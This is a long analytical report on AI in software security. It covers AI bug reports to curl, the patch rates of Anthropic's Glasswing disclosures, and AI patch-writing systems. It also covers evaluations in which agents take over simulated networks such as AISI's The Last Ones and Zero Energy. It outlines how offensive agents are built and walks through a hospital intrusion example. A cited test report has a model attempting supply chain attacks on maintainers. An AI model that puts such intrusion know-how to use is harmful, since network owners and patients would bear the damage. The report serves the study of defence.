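Daniel Stenberg, who has led curl for almost thirty years, complained throughout 2025 about AI "slop", meaning long, confident reports of flaws that didn't exist. Because curl paid rewards for real vulnerabilities, a made-up report took almost no effort to send and might earn money, while the maintainers had to spend time disproving it. The project stopped paying rewards at the start of February 2026. According to AISLE, the programme had paid more than $90,000 for 81 discoveries over seven years.

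Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, estimates that AI scans, mainly with tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities. Such tools can detect when a comment doesn't match the code or when the code violates a network protocol. They can also check curl code for machines the maintainers can't test on.

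After March 2026, curl received practically no invented security reports, but good ones arrived faster than the team could handle them. By late May, the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them.

The Linux Foundation had offered Stenberg access to Mythos, but the access never came, and eventually someone who had it scanned curl for him. The report, which arrived on May 6, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of review, the curl security team confirmed only one, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and the remaining one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had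 been "primarily marketing", but maintained that modern AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than anything before them.

One in five is much lower than the contractors' 89%, but the contractors rated how serious a finding was, while the maintainers first decided whether it was a vulnerability at all. That depends on what the software is supposed to guarantee its users, and the maintainers of Apache POI had disagreed with DARPA's finalists over the same question. curl was also an unusually hard target, since people had checked it for decades and other AI tools had just removed the easier flaws. Stenberg noted that this was only one program and that Mythos might do better on others.

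The Mythos scan hadn't found everything, however. The next curl release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of which AISLE had found, according to *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026). AISLE says its six included the oldest flaw ever reported in curl. That flaw dated from the early 2000s, so it must have been in the code that Mythos examined. An engineer from Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, also spent a week on curl and submitted 22 issues. As of June 12, 2026, the curl team was treating one of them as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly email of that date.

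In August AISLE found six more vulnerabilities in curl, all of low severity, shortly after Stenberg had reported that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic found none. AISLE sells its scanner and probably wouldn't have publicized the comparison if it had lost. But curl's maintainers decided which findings counted, and they had published the other systems' result before AISLE started. It seems that how a model is used can matter as much as which model it is, and that code may still contain vulnerabilities when one system finds none.

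The most automated attempt came in November 2026. Anthropic had started a free service that scans important open-source projects, and a curl maintainer signed up. The first email announced 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the team made of them:

| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
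| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last one was wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing. The service found many mistakes but was bad at telling which were security risks. Its confirmation rate of 11% was below curl's average for the year, although the team had recently become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability. Many findings depended on combinations of options that no real user would choose. Stenberg thought the project might stop using the service if the findings stayed this trivial.

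By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In May its all-time total had been 188. The severity of the flaws was much less striking than their number. In May, Stenberg wrote that every vulnerability of the last few years had been low or medium, though in October the project brought a release forward to fix one it rated high. From October 26, curl asked people to report low and medium flaws in public so that more volunteers could help, because the maintainers had decided they couldn't keep up otherwise. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

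### Who did the checking

Comparing who did what in each case shows a change that the counts of flaws conceal.

| Discovery | Who chose the target | Who checked the result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, September 2024 | Google, from projects in OSS-Fuzz | Fuzzer recorded the crash; a model could sort crashes | Google |
| SQLite, October 2024 | Google's researchers | Software confirmed the crash, then the researchers studied it | Google's researchers |
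| Linux kernel, May 2025 | Heelan | Heelan | Heelan |
| Websites, June 2025 | Companies offering rewards | XBOW's staff | XBOW |
| SQLite, July 2025 | Google's staff, from traces of attackers | Google's staff | Google |
| Opus 4.6 findings, February 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic's staff and outside researchers | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview findings, April 2026 | Anthropic | Contractors, for the 198 they reviewed | The model wrote the reports |
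| curl, May 2026 | Stenberg accepted an offer | curl's maintainers | The model wrote the report; a person ran the scan |
| curl, August 2026 | AISLE | curl's maintainers | AISLE's Stanislav Fort |
| curl, November 2026 | curl's maintainers signed up | curl's maintainers | An automatic email |

People always chose the target, although with the later systems they might only have to name a program. People also had to judge the results. In 2024 and 2025, those who ran the AI usually did this and sent maintainers only the findings they believed. By November 2026, maintainers could receive 45 claims in one email and have to sort the vulnerabilities from the rest themselves. AI had made finding flaws less work partly by leaving more of the judging to these volunteers.

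On the scale used here, autumn 2024 is when AI first found unknown flaws in widely used software outside a contest. By late 2025 maintainers were accepting reports from several independent systems, and in 2026 this became routine. Stenberg writes that all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI to some extent. The third level of maturity also requires patches that maintainers accept, and there is less evidence of those. Some patches that came with the November findings were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often someone on the team had to read the long report, work out what was wrong and write the fix.

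## How much of what AI finds gets fixed?

At curl, AI tools found mistakes faster than a few volunteers could repair them. Project Glasswing gives some idea of how typical that is, because it covers hundreds of projects. Anthropic started it on April 7, 2026, by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. The company also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it publishes running totals for each stage of that work. By November 2, it knew of patches for about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. Organisations that repair their own code seem to do much better, though outsiders can check less of what they say.

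### Six steps from suspicion to repair

Suppose a model reads the image library from the first section and suspects that a size check is missing. Someone first has to reproduce the flaw by building the same version of the library and feeding it a file that makes it fail. This is quick if the report includes such a file. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation says that a report with a working exploit leaves an engineer little to do, because the engineer can verify the exploit right away. Other reports only argue that some code looks dangerous. Cloudflare's chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, told CyberScoop that AI tools tend to report flaws when users ask for them, even if there are none, and that people then have to follow up on these speculative reports.

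The next step is to judge severity. A missing size check matters little if the library only opens files its user made, but it matters a great deal if a website uses the library to open pictures from strangers. The finder then checks that nobody has already fixed the flaw and reports it privately to the maintainers. They design a fix that doesn't break programs that rely on the library, test it, and release a new version.

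A fix can also fail to reach the versions people use. Large projects often support several released versions alongside the main copy of the code, where new work happens, and a fix may be made only in the main copy. Roi Nisimi, who has searched for such cases, calls them "backport gaps" in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). Looking for them used to be very hard and is now very easy, presumably for attackers as well, since anyone can read the fix in the main copy.

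### Where the count falls

Anthropic calls a flaw "disclosed" once it has told the maintainers, even if the public doesn't know about it (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted to a security mailing list in May). The table below says "reported" instead. The November column comes from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), and most of the May column comes from the company's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

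| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after human review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reports with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In just over five months, the share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers produced 532 patches in that time, while Anthropic's total grew by 3,491 reports, or between six and seven for every patch.

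The largest drop in numbers comes before findings are reported to maintainers. The 37,966 candidates are not a count of flaws, because a candidate is any distinct crash or suspicion that a model produces. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six, and judged 6,009 of them valid. Only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers by this route. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are still unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. But the valid findings include duplicates of known flaws and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it is unclear how many still need to be reported.

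According to the May report, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its candidates high or critical, and reviewers, mostly from the outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They found 1,587 (90.6%) valid and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Nine valid findings in ten is a very good rate after the invented reports of 2025, but it covers only findings the model itself rated as serious and is weak evidence about the roughly 16,800 others. Reviewers also agreed with the model's severity ratings less often than in April's smaller review, where 89% had matched exactly. In May they confirmed only 69% of the valid findings as high or critical, even though a change from critical to high didn't count as disagreement.

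Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports by November. Most of the unpatched reports therefore stall after the reply, when someone has to decide what to do and write the fix. Even the 629 patches may include some that users can't yet install. The dashboard describes them as fixes that maintainers have released, but the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that a patch "has landed", which could mean that it has been added to the main copy of the code but not yet released.

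In May Anthropic also reported that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them. The average presumably covers only those 75, so it doesn't reflect how many flaws remain unpatched. Maintainers seem to have put serious flaws first, since they had patched 14% of those and about 2% of the less severe ones.

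### Why so few?

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count of fixes in May. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers get before publication. Some projects patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those patches with Claude and probably misses some. Maintainers also already had too much to do, and some had asked the company to slow down.

The 90-day window was a fair explanation for the shortfall in May, but it could no longer explain most of it by November, when all 1,596 of those early reports were more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches had gone to that batch, three fifths of the reports would have remained unpatched. Some may have been duplicates, and maintainers may have fixed others quietly.

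The third reason has independent support. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now receive hundreds at once. At three a week, 200 reports would have taken more than a year to arrive. Robinson also said many senders no longer know enough to answer maintainers' questions about the flaws they report.

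But the number of reports can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's reports average only seven or eight per project, though maintainers also get reports from others. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, describes a much smaller AI-assisted search run by his own German trade site. The site reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, also eight per project, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits his team's practice of verifying every finding and attaching a reproducible proof before a maintainer sees it. The comparison is rough, because he is describing his own service and doesn't say how severe the flaws were or how he chose the projects, but it fits Arapov's remark about exploits.

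In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft also filtered AI findings carefully, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in twenty became a report.

In October 2026, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its new service, OSS Scanner, therefore sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. In an early trial, professional testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical. Pogorelec reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. That looks far better than the result at curl, where maintainers confirmed five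 vulnerabilities among the 45 findings OSS Scanner sent them in one email. But the trial covered only serious findings, and the testers weren't the maintainers.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified serious reports, so it helps the most overloaded projects least. To support open-source software more generally, Anthropic has donated $4 million to security organisations and set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits can pay for more scanning and for draft patches, but not for the time of someone who knows the code.

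Maintainers will also have less time to patch flaws before details are published. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others, down from the current 90. Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days, and Anthropic says it will try to agree on a manageable pace with each project before sending many findings. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with similar models are likely to find the same flaws soon. But if maintainers keep patching as slowly as they did in 2026, Anthropic will have to either grant many exceptions or publish details of unpatched flaws.

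### What the critics counted

The most persistent critic of these figures is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its initial pace, though he acknowledged that many of them might prove invalid when checked.

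In September, Garrity (2026) criticized the records themselves in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a ledger with one line for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Garrity found that the ledger marked 202 findings as fixed, while the dashboard listed 421 patches. He suspected that Anthropic had produced the ledger partly with AI and not reviewed it properly.

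A reporting delay is a more innocent explanation for some of the gap. Anthropic adds a patch to the dashboard total when it learns of one, but it names the flaw in the ledger only when the disclosure window closes. Under the policy then in force, it generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. The delay can't explain the whole gap, because flaws patched by early September should mostly have appeared in the ledger as fixed by November 2, when it still marked only 217 that way. The records had other problems too. Anthropic later discovered that many of its reported findings were duplicates, and it lowered three of its totals in November as a result.

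Garrity used the ledger again in the next update, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and reported that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September, for a total of 217. Poireault (2026) repeated that total in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen compared the critique with the dashboard, which showed 629 fixes, 208 more than in September. VulnCheck's tracking also suggests that 217 is too low, since it had found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The dashboard's 629 seems the better estimate, and it still leaves seven in eight reports without a known patch.

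VulnCheck also questioned how 94.2% of findings could be valid when Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. Anthropic counts duplicates as valid because the bugs are real. The 94.2% also covers only findings that outside firms reviewed. It is a reasonable measure of how often the models report flaws that don't exist, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many new vulnerabilities maintainers will hear about.

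Garrity's point about severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers usually give their rating in a published security notice, so the comparison probably leaves out most findings they didn't consider vulnerabilities, and the true disagreement may be larger. Overloaded maintainers need to know what to fix first, and a label applied to nine in ten findings gives them almost no help deciding.

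He also found 18 flaws that were patched before Anthropic reported them. In these cases, reviewers worked on a problem that someone else had already solved, which becomes more likely the longer findings wait.

Other critics objected that they couldn't see the evidence. In a short post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". Some secrecy is unavoidable, because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. When the details come out, anyone can compute the fingerprint again and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. But a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the flaw is real, and until the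 details come out, outsiders have to trust the company's totals.

### Fixing one's own code

On April 21, 2026, Mozilla announced that its Firefox 150 browser contained patches for 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview, according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). This was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox 150 alone fixed nearly three times as many flaws as Anthropic could then count as fixed across all the open-source projects it had contacted.

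Firefox is open-source too, but Mozilla's own engineers did the work, and that made the difference. They searched code they knew, could judge findings without writing to strangers, and controlled the date of the next release. They also avoided the wrong reports from strangers that had burdened curl, a problem Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also describes. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", which may be true for an organisation with Mozilla's staff.

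In November, after the 271 fixes, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified another 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities and that the company had given Mozilla suggested fixes (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). By then Mozilla had moved to a faster release cycle. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn about counting such work by CVE entries (*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). Software makers don't have to request an entry for a flaw they discover themselves, and Mozilla used to group many memory flaws under one entry. This weakens VulnCheck's argument that Anthropic's discoveries make up only 0.5% of the year's CVE entries, because many fixes by Glasswing's partners would never appear there.

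Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own software. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic gave no total for how many flaws the partners had fixed, and the closest evidence is indirect, such as a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with more than five times the usual number of patches.

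Companies use Claude Security to scan and repair their own code. In the product's first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing code they own, which they can do without going through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, and doesn't indicate how serious the flaws were or whether the code was in use. A stronger model can't explain the faster patching, because Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview.

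### When a machine writes the patch

If maintainers lack time to write fixes, whoever reports a bug can send a patch with the report. Claude Security does this for companies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, it follows data through the code, explains each suspected flaw, and rates both the flaw's severity and its confidence that the flaw is real. It then prepares a patch for each validated finding on a separate copy of the code. A person reviews the changed lines, and nothing goes into the product without that person's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security* page.

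Google DeepMind had announced a similar system, CodeMender, in October 2025. Its agent uses a debugger and other analysis tools to trace a crash to the mistake that caused it, then writes a patch. It checks the patch with tests and fuzzing, and compares how the old and new programs behave. A second model examines the differences between the old and new code for unintended effects, and the agent revises the patch if any are found. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project, and in six months they had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source software. That puts AI patching at the third level of maturity on this report's scale, real-world use, by October 2025.

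CodeMender can also rewrite code to prevent a whole class of flaws. DeepMind applied it to libwebp, an image library with a memory flaw that attackers exploited in 2023. The agent added annotations that make the compiler insert size checks, so a mistake like the missing check in the earlier example would stop the program instead of letting an attacker take control of it. This could reduce future reports, though maintainers have to accept a larger change at once.

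OpenAI's Aardvark, also announced in October 2025, monitors a project continuously. It builds a description of what the software must protect, then checks each new change against that description. When it finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated copy, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex writes a patch for a person to review. OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of known and planted flaws in a set of test projects, but gave no comparable figure for how many patches were correct. The company renamed the system Codex Security in March 2026.

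Correctness is hard to measure because automatic tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test. This problem predates language models. In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT re-examined patches from three earlier repair programs, which accepted any change that passed a project's tests. The overwhelming majority of the patches were wrong and did little more than delete part of the program. Deleting a feature stops it from crashing, and the tests still pass if none of them use it. The researchers then built a repair program that could only delete code, and it produced at least as many correct patches as any of the three.

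Modern systems do far better than that, but even the most accurate ones in DARPA's contest got roughly one patch in five wrong. If the errors were independent, a maintainer who accepted ten of these patches unread would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of letting in at least one bad one. Reviewing a patch is less work than writing it, but it requires much of the same knowledge of the code.

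## When could language-model agents break into test networks?

The repair systems described so far work on a fixed body of code, whereas an offensive agent has to find its way through a network it has never seen. Until recently, that was too hard for any model. In January 2025, researchers got language models to carry out whole intrusions on test networks, but only by adding software that did much of the technical work. A year later, a model carried out whole intrusions on a few such networks with ordinary hacking tools instead. By November 2026, two models could take over a much better protected network in every attempt they finished, although no one was actively defending it.

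### The parts of an agent

Besides the model, an offensive agent usually has tools, a memory and a planner. The tools carry out the model's commands and typically include a command line, a web browser and the scanners that professional security testers use. The memory records the machines and passwords the agent has found and what it has already tried. The agent needs this record because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The planner tracks the goal and decides which lead to follow next. It can be a second model, a conventional program, or just an instruction to the first model to keep a to-do list. Booz Allen argues that the danger increasingly comes from the whole system, so testing the model alone understates the risk.

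Suppose an agent starts on a receptionist's computer in a hospital and has to reach the patient database. It finds that the computer can open a shared folder containing an old password. The agent saves the password to its memory, and its planner marks it as worth trying elsewhere. The password works on a server, so the agent repeats the search from there, moving between machines until it reaches one with access to the database. Each step is routine for a professional, but a mistake may not cause problems until much later. If the agent copies the password wrongly, it may decide that the password is useless and give up on the only route to the database.

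If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a 20-step intrusion succeeds only about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). In a test of single exploits, the same improvement would only raise the score from 90% to 99%. Agents could therefore do well on short tests while failing on networks, and their network results could later improve suddenly.

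An agent can raise its per-step success rate from 90% to 99% without becoming more skilled by noticing each failure and retrying once, if the retry is as likely to work as the first attempt (1 − 0.1^2 = 0.99). In practice, the retry often fails for the same reason.

### Websites, puzzles and the first networks

Early experiments mostly tested single exploits. In February 2024, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave models a browser and documents about hacking, and asked them to exploit 15 vulnerabilities in websites built for the test. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, exploited 11 of the 15 in at least one of five tries, and succeeded in 43% of individual tries. GPT-3.5 exploited one, and the open models exploited none. The team also had the agent look for flaws in about 50 real websites that seemed neglected, and it found one flaw.

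Two months later the group tested 15 n-days in real software. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them when the agent had the public description of the flaw, and only one without it. The experiment therefore mostly measured how well the model could turn a description into an exploit. That skill is useful to attackers because n-days usually have public descriptions. With only 15 flaws tested, the true success rate with descriptions could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%. The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that exploits for many of the flaws were already public, and that the agent might have found them because it could search the web. Outsiders couldn't easily check this because the group had withheld its prompts at OpenAI's request.

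Cybench, which Stanford researchers released in August 2024, made comparison easier. It has 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions and records how long the fastest human team took to solve each. The best model at the time solved 17.5% of them without help, and no model solved one that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) listed 55% as the best result, but the same month Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the puzzles it was given, with 30 tries at each.

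In January 2025, Brian Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether language models could move through a network, which none of the work above involved. They used ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, one of them modelled on the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax. Without help, even the large models didn't complete any attack. They tended to choose irrelevant actions or get the commands wrong. The researchers then put a program called Incalmo between the model and the network. The model could give a general order, such as to scan a network or take over a machine, and Incalmo translated it into working commands. Incalmo also kept a record of what the agent had learned and listed the possible routes. With this help, models succeeded on nine of the ten networks, and small models with Incalmo did better than large ones without it.

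So the models could already plan an intrusion to some extent but couldn't carry it out. This counts as a first demonstration only if one accepts the use of Incalmo, since people had written the parts that the models were worst at. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete attacks on some of the same networks, including the Equifax copy, using only standard tools. The first level of maturity can therefore be dated to January 2025 at the earliest, though January 2026 is safer.

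### The British test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced models can do, has measured many models on the same *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. It has used The Last Ones most. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an AISI paper, describes this range as having about 20 machines in four separate parts of a company network. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a company with industrial equipment.

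AISI usually lets an agent use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average, while Opus 4.6 completed almost ten. The table shows results with the full 100 million.

| Model | Results published | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | None |
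| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2, best open model in June | July 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3, open model | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the Cooling Tower network. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, making it the first to complete both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

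Agents seem to have completed the early steps fairly reliably and then stalled at a few hard ones. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finished three times in ten would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time, and would complete 18 steps on average. The early Mythos Preview averaged 22. Kimi K3 averaged 17, where the same calculation predicts about 12. AISI notes that an agent may stall because it lacks the skill for that step or because it has lost its way, and the step counts don't show which.

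More computing also helped, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. An attacker can buy more computing without knowing anything about hacking. A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which made the least progress.

GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run privately with the safeguards removed. In July, AISI put such models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on its hacking tests, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint test by UK AISI and its American government counterpart, CAISI, in which Kimi K3 took over a small, weakly defended network in one of ten attempts. This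 showed that such a takeover no longer required a closed model.

### How fast the tasks got longer

AISI has also tried to measure the speed of progress, using shorter tasks that test particular skills. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. From a model's results, it calculates a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes.

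In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means growth of almost sixfold a year instead of almost threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Leaving out any one model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data on general software work from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, so much of the progress in hacking probably came from models getting better at long computer tasks of any kind.

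The estimates for the newest models are much less reliable. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI allowed just 2.5 million tokens per task. The results showed that its time horizon was long, but they couldn't be used to measure how long.

### Writing the exploit

An intruder may need a new exploit to get into a well-maintained network. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon, tests whether a model can write one for a flaw it is told about. According to UK AISI and CAISI, it uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. A model earns credit in stages, first for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, then for reading and changing memory that should be off limits, then for taking control of what the program does next, and finally for running code of its own choosing.

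Only the last stage gives an attacker full control, so a model can score respectably without producing a usable exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July without completing one. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading US models averaged 76.2% but completed only 20 of 41 exploits. ExploitGym, another academic benchmark from spring 2026, also measures how well models develop exploits. In May Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the strongest model on both. Anthropic had supported the development of both benchmarks, though the later British and American results make a large bias on ExploitBench unlikely.

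OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench in September, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. It could also exploit a flaw without being given a description of it, which GPT-4 had almost always needed in 2024. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, describes how the model found and exploited several zero-days that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed, including flaws in a widely used database system and in mobile devices.

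### A network without a planted way in

The builders of AISI's earlier ranges put a weak route into each one. Its newest range, Zero Energy, has no such route and follows many of the usual recommendations for protecting a network. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's NCSC reviewed the design. AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on December 1, 2026.

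GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models made and tested guesses about the network, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

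GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, although in the summer it had come close to completing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Near-perfect results on a weakly protected network were therefore a poor guide to performance on a better-protected one, and the same could be true of the next step up from Zero Energy. Twelve wins out of twelve also leave the true success rate uncertain, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would win all twelve in about one in 20 such tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that the public version has.

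Open models hadn't reached this level. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026), an open model from October matched a closed one from June on three new ranges with stronger security, but neither completed the hardest range.

### Nobody was watching

The largest difference between these ranges and a real network is that no security staff respond to what the agent does, so setting off an alarm has no consequences. A failed attempt only uses up tokens, and the agent can keep trying until something works. On a defended network, each attempt could get the agent thrown out. If that risk were 2% per action, the agent would get through 100 actions only about 13% of the time (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). The ranges also start after the agent has gained initial access, though AISI's shorter tasks test some of the skills needed to get in.

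In March 2026 the NCSC observed that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents an open set of test networks with some defences, reported similar results in June. The agents it tested sometimes got past the defences on a machine but left warning signs, and results varied a lot from run to run. The best system, built on GPT-5.5, completed 32% of the tasks that followed a first foothold, and 46% with more specific hints. Both findings predate GPT-6 Astra, and it's unclear how well they apply to it.

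Zhuo and colleagues argue that attackers don't need reliable agents, because they can try thousands of targets and profit from a few. An attacker who pays $50 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten spends $500 per break-in on average, which is little compared with what a company might pay to recover its data. This argument is strongest for small organisations, which often have nobody watching the network at night, so a range without defenders may be fairly realistic for them. For a bank with a full-time security team, even the Zero Energy result doesn't establish that an agent could get in unnoticed.

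November 2026 therefore seems a reasonable date for when offensive agents reached reliable test performance on networks without active defenders. The evidence for this date covers fewer test cases than the evidence that DARPA's bug-finding systems had reached the same level by August 2025. Those systems had worked through 48 challenges in 24 projects.

### An attack outside the test

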